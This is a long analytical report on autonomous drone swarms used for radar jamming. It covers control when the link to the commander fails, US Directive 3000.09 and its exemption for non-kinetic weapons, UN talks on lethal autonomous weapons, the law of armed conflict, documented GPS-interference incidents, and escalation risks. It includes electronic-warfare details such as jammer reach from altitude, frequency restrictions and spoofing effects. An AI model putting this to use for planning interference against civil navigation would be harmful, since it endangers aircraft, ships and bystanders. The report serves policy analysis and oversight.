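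In that case she would still see thirty drones moving across a live map and might assume that she could recall them. The Orchestrator guidance requires software to show realistically what communication is available, "preventing false assumptions of control". A simple version would show the time of the last order that the drones acknowledged, next to the time of their last report.

The drones need a rule for what to do when they lose their link to her. In the coastal mission, the link fails at 02:30, and at 02:32 the rescue helicopter needs a frequency that the drones are jamming.

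| Rule at loss of link | Jamming ends | Transports lose cover before 02:40 for | Helicopter's frequency stays blocked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop transmitting and wait | 02:30 | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Return at once | 02:30 | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Continue for five minutes, then stop | 02:35 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Continue to the deadline | 02:40 | 0 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Continue until done | As late as 02:53 | 0 minutes | Up to 21 minutes |

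Stopping protects the helicopter best, but it lets the defenders end the jamming of their radars by jamming the commander's radio. Drones that wait in the box can resume if the link comes back at 02:33, although they use up their batteries and remain exposed in the meantime. Drones that return may regain contact sooner because they fly towards her transmitter, but after three minutes they are 5 km out of position.

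Continuing to the deadline keeps the transports covered and limits the harm to a known time, while continuing until the task is done sets no such limit. A strike drone's task ends when it hits the target, but a jamming drone can't tell whether the jamming is working or the transports are safe, so in practice it might transmit until its battery ran out. That would be at about 02:53 if the drone from the earlier battery calculation saved nothing for the flight home.

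The commander's own rule, to turn back after fifteen minutes of silence, had no effect because the deadline came first. It would have shortened the mission only if the link had failed before 02:25. A shorter timer would protect bystanders better, but brief gaps in contact would set it off more often. Suppose she sends a signal every minute and each has a 50% chance of getting through. A timer that runs out after five missed signals in a row would end almost half of all forty-minute missions early, compared with about one in 2,400 for a timer that runs out after fifteen. Deliberate jamming tends to cause long gaps, so both timers would end more missions early against defenders who knew which frequency to attack.

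A commander's veto has no effect until it reaches the drones. While the link works, her silence means that she has seen no reason to intervene. If the link fails, the drones also receive nothing, but she may be ordering them to stop. The software can't distinguish these cases unless she also sends regular signals to confirm that the link works. Even then, the software can detect only that contact has been lost, and it has to follow whatever rule she chose before launch.

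She could instead give permission for five minutes at a time, and the drones would stop unless she renewed it. This brings mission-level control closer to approval of each action, but it makes the swarm just as dependent on the link as that would. Under any rule, either the mission can continue without the link or the defenders can stop it by cutting the link.

The order could set different rules for different actions. After losing contact, the drones might keep jamming the tracking radars' frequencies but stop transmitting on any frequency that civilians also use. That would have freed the helicopter's frequency at 02:30 if she had listed it as one that civilians also use. The order also needs a fallback for requests for permission that go unanswered. The coastal drones leave unknown signals alone until they get an answer, so after 02:30 they would not jam an unfamiliar radar.

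Machines can also record what they do while out of contact. In a later Swedish test with ground computers, described by Tom's Hardware, the developers weakened one computer's connection and then cut it. The computer went on processing images at full speed and stored its detections. When the connection returned, it first sent a signal that it was working, then critical alerts. A commander can use such a record to find out what happened and change her next order, but she can't veto what the machine does while it is out of contact.

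Working without a link also takes energy. TechRadar quotes a developer who warns that every processor on a small platform competes with propulsion, sensing and communications. If extra computing used 50 watts throughout the flight, the drone from the battery calculation could jam for 31 minutes instead of 40. The translator can stay on the ground, where the commander can correct it before launch, but any software that reinterprets the order after the link fails has to run on board.

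### Whether limits set in advance are enough

Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say that a gunner who checks the target and its surroundings has given up control. Supporters of mission-level control can argue that the coastal commander has done more, because she has set the area, the forbidden actions and the minute at which the jamming ends, and the radars will work again afterwards. An enemy can also exploit a dependable link by blocking it or imitating her recall order. Overland AI (2025), an American company that sells software for directing groups of ground vehicles, says that autonomy can cope without communications "only if" the commander makes the intent clear at the outset, a reasonable condition despite the company's commercial interest.

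The comparison with a shell is weaker on time. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and conditions can change far more during a forty-minute mission. The commander therefore has to foresee more the longer the drones are allowed to act without hearing from anyone. If something that would justify stopping the mission happens in the area once every five hours on average, the chance of it happening is about 0.3% during one minute, 3% during the ten minutes after 02:30 and 12% over the whole mission.

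She can foresee some problems. Her order could exempt the frequencies that local rescue services use, which would have solved the helicopter's problem without any link. The drones could also stop jamming for one second in every ten to listen for distress calls that the jamming would otherwise hide. This would reduce their jamming time by a tenth.

Limits set in advance are therefore a reasonable substitute for a veto when the period out of contact is short, the effects are temporary and people know the area well. Ten minutes of jamming on carefully chosen frequencies could meet these conditions. If drones carrying explosives made an open-ended search for targets, a mistake would be permanent and the order would have to anticipate everyone who might enter the area, so advance limits would not be enough. Defense One notes that US policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgement rather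 than a human operator. A commander can exercise a good deal of judgement before launch, but only with what she knows at the time. If the transports turned back at 02:31, she would know that the jamming no longer had a purpose, but the drones would be out of contact and would continue until 02:40.

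## What the written rules require

The coastal commander set an area, a deadline and a list of forbidden actions because she might lose contact with her drones. American policy on autonomous weapons allows commanders to exercise their judgement this way before launch, and the rules under discussion at the United Nations could also allow it. Both are clearest about explosive weapons. The American requirements are less strict for drones that only transmit signals, and the UN text may not cover those drones.

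### Judgement before launch

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how American forces develop, test and use weapons that can act on their own. It covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". Kinetic force works by impact or explosion, so jamming is non-kinetic.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank or a general class of targets does not. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

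The commander's swarm is autonomous by these definitions because she let it jam a class of targets, namely any radar in the area that matched a marked entry in the drones' library. If she had picked three radars herself, the swarm would be semi-autonomous, but it would have to ignore the radar that started up behind the hill. The Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a similar problem. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

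The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each action, so mission-level control can satisfy it.

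The limits on time and place are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. A swarm that has lost its link can't get instructions, so it would have to stop. It could therefore keep jamming until the 02:40 deadline, but not until its batteries ran out. These limits don't protect the rescue helicopter, because the drones can block its frequency without breaking either one. The directive also doesn't define "area" for a radio signal that continues past the border.

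Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the system runs. No public trial of a jamming swarm has come close to meeting that standard.

### Which drones need senior approval

The US directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before American forces field them. It allows offensive, fully autonomous weapons once the officials agree. Just Security's reading, that the US military doesn't currently authorise such weapons, makes the directive sound more restrictive than it is.

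Paragraph 1.2.d lists four exceptions to this review. The fourth is for autonomous weapons that "apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. Jamming a radar fits that description. The 2012 version of the directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The 2023 version leaves the example out. This probably changes little, although "some" implied that other forms might not qualify.

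The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities altogether. For a mixed swarm, the most likely results are these:

| Part of the swarm | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with receivers only | No | It is an unarmed platform |
| Decoy with no explosive or transmitter | Probably not | It is also unarmed, unless the Pentagon counts the decoy itself as a weapon |
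| Drone that jams radars or sends them false echoes | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment |
| Drone that breaks into a command post's software by radio | Probably not | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Explosive drone that attacks a radar an operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous, as long as it has no autonomous mode |
| Explosive drone that chooses its own radar | Yes | No exception covers it |
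| Single system with jammers and explosive drones that choose their own targets | Yes | The exception is for weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force |

A jammer excepted from senior review still needs testing and a legal review under the directive. Its design must also leave room for human judgement, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require a record of why the exception applies. The directive would impose none of these requirements if officials classed the same drone as unarmed. That classification depends on the definition of a weapon system, which the directive leaves to a separate military dictionary. The better reading is that the directive covers jammers, because an exception for non-kinetic weapons would be pointless if a device had to explode to be a weapon.

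Two of the other exceptions are for defensive weapons, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from saturation attacks. Both exceptions apply only if an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The exception that covers jamming has no such condition. American forces could therefore field a swarm designed to jam while out of contact, when nobody could stop it, without ever submitting it to the senior officials.

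How the Pentagon draws the boundary of a "system" matters just as much. Suppose ten drones jam and locate radars, and an eleventh carries explosives. If the eleven are one system and the explosive drone picks its own target, the officials must review the whole group. If the explosive drone is a separate weapon that an operator aims at a radar the others found, neither part needs review. Yet the software on the ten drones determines which radars the operator sees, and so strongly influences what the eleventh destroys. Just Security suggests that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms more than in any single weapon.

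A commander in the field can't add explosives to an exempt swarm without specific approval. The directive makes the heads of the combatant commands responsible for preventing unapproved changes of this kind. However, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

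A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warns that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He adds that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, whose government might then restrict American bases or flights. A swarm that recognises targets by their signals would be vulnerable to this, because an enemy could place a transmitter that imitates a listed radar next to a friendly unit. None of Gallego's six questions mentions electronic attack, so even full answers might have left the exception for jammers unexplained.

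The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it had already changed its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. The new doctrine, approved in April, describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements could both be true, since the official was describing the present.

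The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use such drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo dated 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets targets of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for initial operating capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials who wrote the memo think Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass it.

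The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and doesn't mention testing or human judgement. That may mean little, since a mission statement doesn't have to repeat every rule. The proposed powers matter more, because the command would have "service-like authorities" and so could help develop the drones as well as use them. Under the 2023 directive, officials outside the command would still review most of its autonomous weapons, but for an exempt jamming swarm, the organisation that wanted it could do more of the checking itself.

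Suppliers can set their own limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over several matters, including the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security treats the dispute as evidence that the directive's definitions now matter well outside the Pentagon. They would also matter for jamming if a contract banned "fully autonomous weapons" without defining the term. One side could argue that the ban covers software that selects radars to jam, because the directive's definition does, and the other that the phrase means weapons that kill.

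### What the UN text covers

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or too injurious. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applies if a person set the type of target beforehand, as the coastal commander did.

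Despite the word "lethal", the draft includes weapons used to damage objects or cause injury. It doesn't mention jamming, and jamming a radar doesn't damage it, so a drone that can only jam is probably outside the definition. This isn't certain, because the draft gives damage and injury as examples and doesn't define "engage". A mixed swarm is easier to classify. If the jammers find radars for explosive drones that then attack on their own, all the drones could be components of one integrated weapon.

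The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Shortly before, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a system that chooses its own targets within a class.

The chair's reading of the UN definition is stricter than the American approach in one respect. Under the directive, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous, and so avoid senior review, if its makers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Just Security notes that armed forces already field some capable weapons as semi-autonomous purely through doctrine and policy. On the chair's reading, policy alone would not exclude those weapons from the UN definition.

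The December draft also proposed limits close to those in a mission-level order. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and the system shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person involved. The coastal order already includes most of these limits, but it sets no maximum number of radars. The draft also says states should make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can deactivate itself. Because of the "or", a swarm that nobody can recall could comply if it deactivates itself at a deadline.

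Before adopting the draft, states removed its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability but kept the requirement for human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). For swarms, the most serious loss is predictability, because people often can't foresee what each drone will do. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria, which took part in the talks, also complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

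### The November conference and national positions

In November 2026 the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

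Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Members of the existing treaty decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch reports that 70 of the 128 members (55%) supported negotiations by September, but a majority is not enough to start them.

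Britain and China were both cautious at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Britain praised the agreed report and wanted the next mandate to have broad support and draw on legal, military and technical experts. China supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. Neither country called for or ruled out a binding treaty in its statement, and neither mentioned electronic attack. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China had already listed a lethal payload and the impossibility of stopping the weapon among the basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. A jamming drone would not qualify because it has no lethal payload.

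Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement. In the September transcript, Türkiye came closest to describing mission-level control. It put on record that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, and does not require direct, constant control of a weapon. That is one government's interpretation, but no delegation objected in the exchange that followed.

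The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. In a paper for the September session, it also recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A missile battery's radar meets that test. A civilian airport's radar that passes data to the battery may be a lawful target because of how the defenders use it, but it isn't military by nature. If the rule applied to jamming, the commander would have to keep such radars off the swarm's target list and find another way to deal with them.

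### When jamming is an attack

The law of armed conflict already applies to drone swarms. Its strictest rules on protecting civilians apply to "attacks", which the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

Lawyers usually judge whether an act is violent by its foreseeable consequences. Jamming that hides aircraft from a radar for forty minutes and leaves the equipment intact would not normally be an attack by itself. Spoofing can be an attack if the drones feed a false position to an enemy missile or aircraft and a crash is foreseeable, because the result is as violent as shooting it down. A microwave pulse that permanently burns out a radar's electronics would also be an attack, although it could still fall within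 the American exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Lawyers disagree about cases where equipment stops working for a long time without physical damage.

If an operation is an attack, the people who plan it must aim only at military targets and do everything feasible to verify them. They must take precautions to limit civilian harm, and may not go ahead if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive. A commander who has lost her link to the drones can't do that. The law requires only what is feasible, but she could foresee the loss before launch, so her precautions include setting a deadline and a rule for what the drones do if they lose contact.

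Armed forces have legal duties even when their jamming isn't an attack. They must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and must respect and protect medical aircraft. If the rescue helicopter in the coastal mission were a recognised medical aircraft, the drones' interference with its radio would raise a legal problem whether or not the jamming was an attack.

Additional Protocol I lists decoys and misinformation among lawful ruses of war, so the drones may imitate the radar echo of a military aircraft. They may not misuse the identification signals of medical aircraft, or pretend to be civilian in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. If the software selects what to imitate, its designers have to rule out those identities in advance.

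### Whether jammers deserve lighter rules

One argument for lighter rules is that jamming is reversible. When it stops, the radar works again and its crew is alive. If strict rules made jammers slower to approve than explosives, commanders might bomb radars they could have jammed. That could happen under the American directive if the exception were removed, because an explosive drone that attacks only targets chosen by an operator would still not need senior review.

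Requiring the commander to approve each response to a radar's frequency changes would also make the swarm too slow to be useful, without giving her any real control.

The strongest objection to an exception based on the payload is that it ignores what happens while the radar is jammed. Israel's jamming in the Bekaa Valley in 1982 was temporary, but it helped aircraft bomb the launchers. Someone who decides which radars to suppress, and when, helps decide where the bombs can fall. The exception also ignores harm to others that may last longer than the jamming, for example if a civilian aircraft loses its navigation signal at a bad moment.

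The need for speed is a good reason to let software choose frequencies, power and timing against radars that a person has already approved. It is a weaker reason to let software add a radar to the list or treat an unknown signal as hostile, because those decisions are often slower. A revised directive could keep the exception for swarms that jam only listed radars and stop at a fixed time. It could require senior approval for a swarm that selects unfamiliar transmitters itself, or that clears the way for a strike while nobody can stop it.

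## Effects on civilians, friendly forces and escalation

A signal meant to jam a radar also reaches aircraft, ships and friendly troops that use the same frequencies, and the defender has to guess what the jamming means. There is no confirmed use of a jamming swarm in combat, so there are no records of one harming bystanders. The closest evidence comes from transmitters on land, and probably on ships, that block or falsify satellite navigation signals.

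### Civil aircraft and ships

Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of satellite-navigation interference in 2022, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026), a Latvian news report. It recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Governments around the Baltic told the UN's civil aviation body that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, and 27.4% of all flights in April, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. The count of flights is much larger than Latvia's count of cases partly because it covers a wider area and one case can affect many flights.

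Official figures for ships are scarcer because many countries treat them as sensitive. Estonia has reported at least 60 cases in its waters since the start of 2024, according to *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku*, an article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* that draws on an investigation by *The Times*.

Soon after war broke out in the Persian Gulf on 28 February 2026, analysts at the company Starboard Maritime Intelligence found a cumulative total of at least 1,000 affected ships there, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. A witness at a British parliamentary hearing, quoted in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), said that jamming hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026.

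The count of 970 ships a day is hard to reconcile with the traffic through the strait. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British naval office that monitors merchant shipping in the region, implies that only about 21 ships a day passed through with their trackers on between early June and early July. The 970 may include ships elsewhere in the Gulf, or the witness may have given the wrong year, since the same number circulated after the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

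The best-known recent case near the Black Sea is also doubtful. In August 2025 a plane carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reportedly lost satellite navigation on its way to Plovdiv in Bulgaria. TRT World repeats the early account, in which the pilots circled for nearly an hour and landed using paper charts. The flight-tracking company Flightradar24 found that the plane transmitted data indicating good navigation signals throughout and took only nine minutes longer than scheduled. A clearer case dates from June 2017, when at least 20 ships off the Russian port of Novorossiysk received positions that placed them at an inland airport.

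### Twenty minutes over the North Sea

The best-documented incident of 2026 happened outside these regions. On the evening of 9 November, aircraft over the Netherlands, eastern England and north-western Germany lost satellite navigation. The interference lasted from 18:08 to 18:27 Dutch time, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). At 18:19 a KLM crew reported that both of its satellite receivers had failed. At 18:21 a Lufthansa pilot reported losing one system and, soon after, the other, according to Infostart's *Több tucat utasszállító gépnél lépett fel váratlan navigációs zavar egyszerre* (2026).

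Seven of the affected flights were heading for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where the interference disrupted satellite-based approaches and controllers guided all seven in safely. LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* raises the total from about 80 aircraft to about 140, around 40 of them in or near airspace under British control. But Britain's air traffic control provider said no pilot had reported interference that day, so a count of pilots' reports could have missed the British part of the incident.

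*GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an analysis by the aviation data company Hexbird, places the probable source of the interference at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. The analysis used signals in which airliners broadcast their position and its accuracy. A transmitter 20 metres above the sea has a clear line of sight to an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 430 km away, but the Earth's curvature hides lower aircraft at that distance, so the pattern of affected and unaffected aircraft gives clues to the transmitter's location and height.

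Six Russian-flagged vessels were in the wider area, three of them cargo ships in a convoy with the corvette *Stoikiy*. A former naval intelligence officer thought the warship was the most likely source. LBC reports that Hexbird could neither confirm nor rule out the convoy as the source, and a Dutch regulator is investigating.

The public daily map of interference stayed green. It turns red only where more than 10% of the aircraft passing through in 24 hours detected interference. Twenty minutes is 1.4% of a day, and the coastal mission's forty minutes of jamming would be 2.8%. A government that relied on the daily map could easily miss the harm such a mission did to air traffic.

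Attribution was no easier two weeks later, when interference around Stockholm lasted for days. Sweden's transport agency called the scale exceptional but had no concrete evidence for naming a state, according to the Ukrainian news report *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями GPS* (Європейська правда, 2026). A Danish naval officer suspected a Russian show of strength. That same weekend, though, a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland, so Russia may have been jamming to protect its shipping. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026), an analyst attributes the signal over Stockholm to a ship with its tracker switched off.

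Iran is the obvious suspect for GPS jamming in the Gulf, but Starboard's analysts told The Insider that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be jamming to misdirect satellite-guided weapons. Jacobs reports in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* that analysts also suspect American forces of jamming to shield their bases.

It can also be hard to tell whether interference caused an accident. When the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the Emirates in June 2025, someone was interfering with GPS in the area, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding*. Lloyd's List found that *Front Eagle*'s tracking signal had been disturbed more than 24 hours earlier. But the Emirati energy ministry preliminarily blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause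 Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), and *Front Eagle*'s owner denied any link to the conflict. Nearby interference makes an accident more likely, but it doesn't show what the crew was relying on when they turned.

### What carries over to a swarm

Ground transmitters caused most of these incidents, and none of the accounts attributes one to a swarm. Estonian officials trace the interference in the Baltic mainly to Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. Ivo Müürsepp, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, describes a reported network of small jammers on Russian phone masts, each covering a radius of about 25 km (ERR News, *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*). Their main purpose is to protect Russian sites from drones.

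The totals are therefore a poor guide to what a swarm would do. Polish researchers recorded interference in the Gulf of Gdańsk that lasted up to 20 hours at a time, which small batteries couldn't sustain. Most of these transmitters also target satellite navigation, whereas the coastal commander's drones target radars. Radar and satellite navigation frequencies partly overlap, because some long-range radars work between 1,215 and 1,400 megahertz, a range that includes one of the frequencies GPS satellites use.

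A swarm could do less harm than the aircraft it replaces. With equal antennas and the same bearing, thirty one-watt drones 10 km from a radar jam it as strongly as a 3,000-watt aircraft jammer 100 km away. A ship 50 km from the drones would receive a hundredth of the interference it would receive at the same distance from the aircraft. This favours small jammers, provided they stay close to the radar and use no more power than they need.

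Height, however, extends a jammer's reach. Interference from Russia doesn't reach Tallinn Airport because the Earth's curvature blocks it at low altitude, according to ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*. A transmitter on a 20-metre mast has a clear line to a ship's antenna 10 metres above the water out to about 31 km. From a drone at 1,000 metres, that distance is about 143 km. A flying jammer could therefore affect people whom the horizon protects from one on the ground.

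The effects can also spread to ships whose own receivers work properly. Ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, so a ship with a false position passes the error on to its neighbours. Jacobs describes tracking maps of the Gulf on which hundreds of ships appeared in circles, some of them on land.

The reassuring record in aviation is the evidence that applies least to swarms. Airliners coped on 9 November because they have motion sensors and can use ground beacons, and because controllers could guide them. Eric Schouten, a former Dutch intelligence officer, told LBC that the danger would rise if jamming coincided with a failure of air traffic control systems. A swarm that jams radars and radio links could cause both at once if civil controllers use the same frequencies. Ships already have fewer alternatives than aircraft, according to a Lithuanian official cited by Rzeczpospolita.

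### Interference with one's own side

Apart from its targets, the people closest to the coastal commander's jamming are her own forces. The transports need radios and navigation, and a nearby allied ship may be using radar in the same part of the spectrum as the radar she wants to jam. The National reports that Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. Jamming that blocks the enemy's satellite navigation can also disable many of these systems.

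The swarm's jamming can also drown out the radar signals its own sensors need to detect. Suppose a listening drone is 10 km from a ten-kilowatt radar and 360 metres from a drone with a 50-watt jammer. If the radar points elsewhere, and its side lobes send no more power towards the listening drone than a simple antenna would, the jammer's signal arrives nearly four times as strong as the radar's. The swarm needs gaps in its jamming to detect whether the radar has changed frequency.

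Allies therefore divide up the spectrum before an operation. American planners list three kinds of restricted frequencies. Nobody may jam "taboo" frequencies, which include international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic, and "guarded" ones carry enemy traffic that intelligence officers want to keep hearing. Allies have to combine their lists, which is awkward because each may want to keep its wartime radar frequencies secret. Software that picks frequencies in flight needs the combined list on board, including when each restriction applies.

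In the first days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia used jamming and decoys against Ukrainian air defences, according to *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (2022), a RUSI study by Bronk, Reynolds and Watling. The jamming disrupted Ukrainian radars, but it also cut Russian ground units off from each other. Russia scaled it back within days, and Ukrainian missile batteries recovered much of their effectiveness. The study relies heavily on Ukrainian interviews, so it may not show every reason for the Russian decision. It is still the best evidence that a force may have to stop jamming an air defence even when the jamming works.

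### How jamming could widen a war

Jamming could cause escalation because a defender whose radar is blinded can't tell whether an attack is coming. In the Bekaa and over Baghdad, bombs did follow soon after jamming or decoys. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h covers 600 km in forty minutes, and a defender who waits to find out may lose the aircraft and missiles needed to answer a strike. The defender is therefore under pressure to fire at uncertain contacts or hit back early.

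The pressure to escalate is greater if the radar also helps warn of nuclear attack. Acton (2018), in *Escalation through Entanglement*, argues that attacks on systems with both conventional and nuclear roles could look like preparation for a nuclear strike, even when the attacker intends only a conventional war. Most radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles have little to do with nuclear warning, but a search radar may send data to several networks, and an attacker may not know which ones.

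Autonomy adds a risk that a conventional jamming aircraft doesn't pose in the same way. When another listed radar starts up in the area, the drones can add it to their targets without further human approval. The defenders see the attack spread and may reasonably conclude that someone decided to spread it. If the two governments agreed by telephone at 02:32 to stop, the commander couldn't stop the attack until the time limit expired at 02:40.

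Wong and colleagues (2020) tested a broader version of this worry in a RAND wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis in which all had autonomous forces, and could set how much freedom the machines had. Some used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines also led to unintended escalation. The game shows how accidental escalation could happen, but one game isn't enough to estimate its likelihood.

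Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger test in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. Players who feared for their own system didn't rush to use nuclear weapons, but some delegated the authority to launch or automated the launch. Teams that held the cyber weapon tended to attack more aggressively. If jamming works similarly, the attacker's confidence may be a bigger danger than the defender's panic. That similarity is far from certain, because a disabled command system and a jammed radar screen present different problems.

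The reply to the escalation argument is that jamming can be milder than bombing, because it is reversible and leaves the defender's government with no deaths to avenge. Drones may also restrain the attacker's side. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave national security professionals crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone. Sending drones instead of jets may therefore make the attacker's own government less likely to escalate after a loss.

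Recent events also suggest that interference doesn't lead automatically to war. Baltic governments have put up with years of satellite jamming. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a nuclear early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, although *The Washington Post* reported that American officials told Kyiv they were worried. But the Baltic jamming wasn't clearing a path for aircraft, and Russia had other early-warning radars. Jamming is the milder choice when it replaces bombing, but if bombing may follow, the defender can't count on the jamming being reversible, because only the attacker knows when it will end.

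### Limits a drone can check

A drone can measure its own frequency, power and transmission time, but it usually can't detect the effect on a distant receiver or predict what a radar's owner will conclude. Useful limits on harm therefore apply to quantities the drone can measure, with a margin for the effects it can't.

| Harm | Limit to set before launch | Can a drone observe a breach? |
|---|---|---|
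| Civil aircraft and ships lose satellite navigation | No transmission on or near satellite frequencies; a cap on power and height | It can check frequency, power and height, but not whether a distant receiver has failed |
| Jamming blocks a rescue radio | A ban on rescue frequencies, with regular pauses to listen for calls | It can check its own frequencies; it may miss a call from behind a hill |
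| A civil airport's radar goes blind | A list of excluded radars, and no jamming towards the airport | It can check its direction and recognise a known signal, but can't see the controller's screen |
| Friendly radios and radars fail | The allies' combined frequency list, with times | It can check against the list it carries, but won't know of changes after the link fails |
| The swarm deafens its own sensors | A shared timetable for jamming and listening | Yes, its receivers can measure the noise |
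| Jamming reaches a nuclear-warning radar | A closed list of permitted radars, with the rest excluded | It can tell if a signal isn't on the list, but not what the owner uses a listed radar for |
| The defender expects a larger attack | A fixed end time and a maximum number of radars | It can count minutes and radars, but can't observe what the defender believes |
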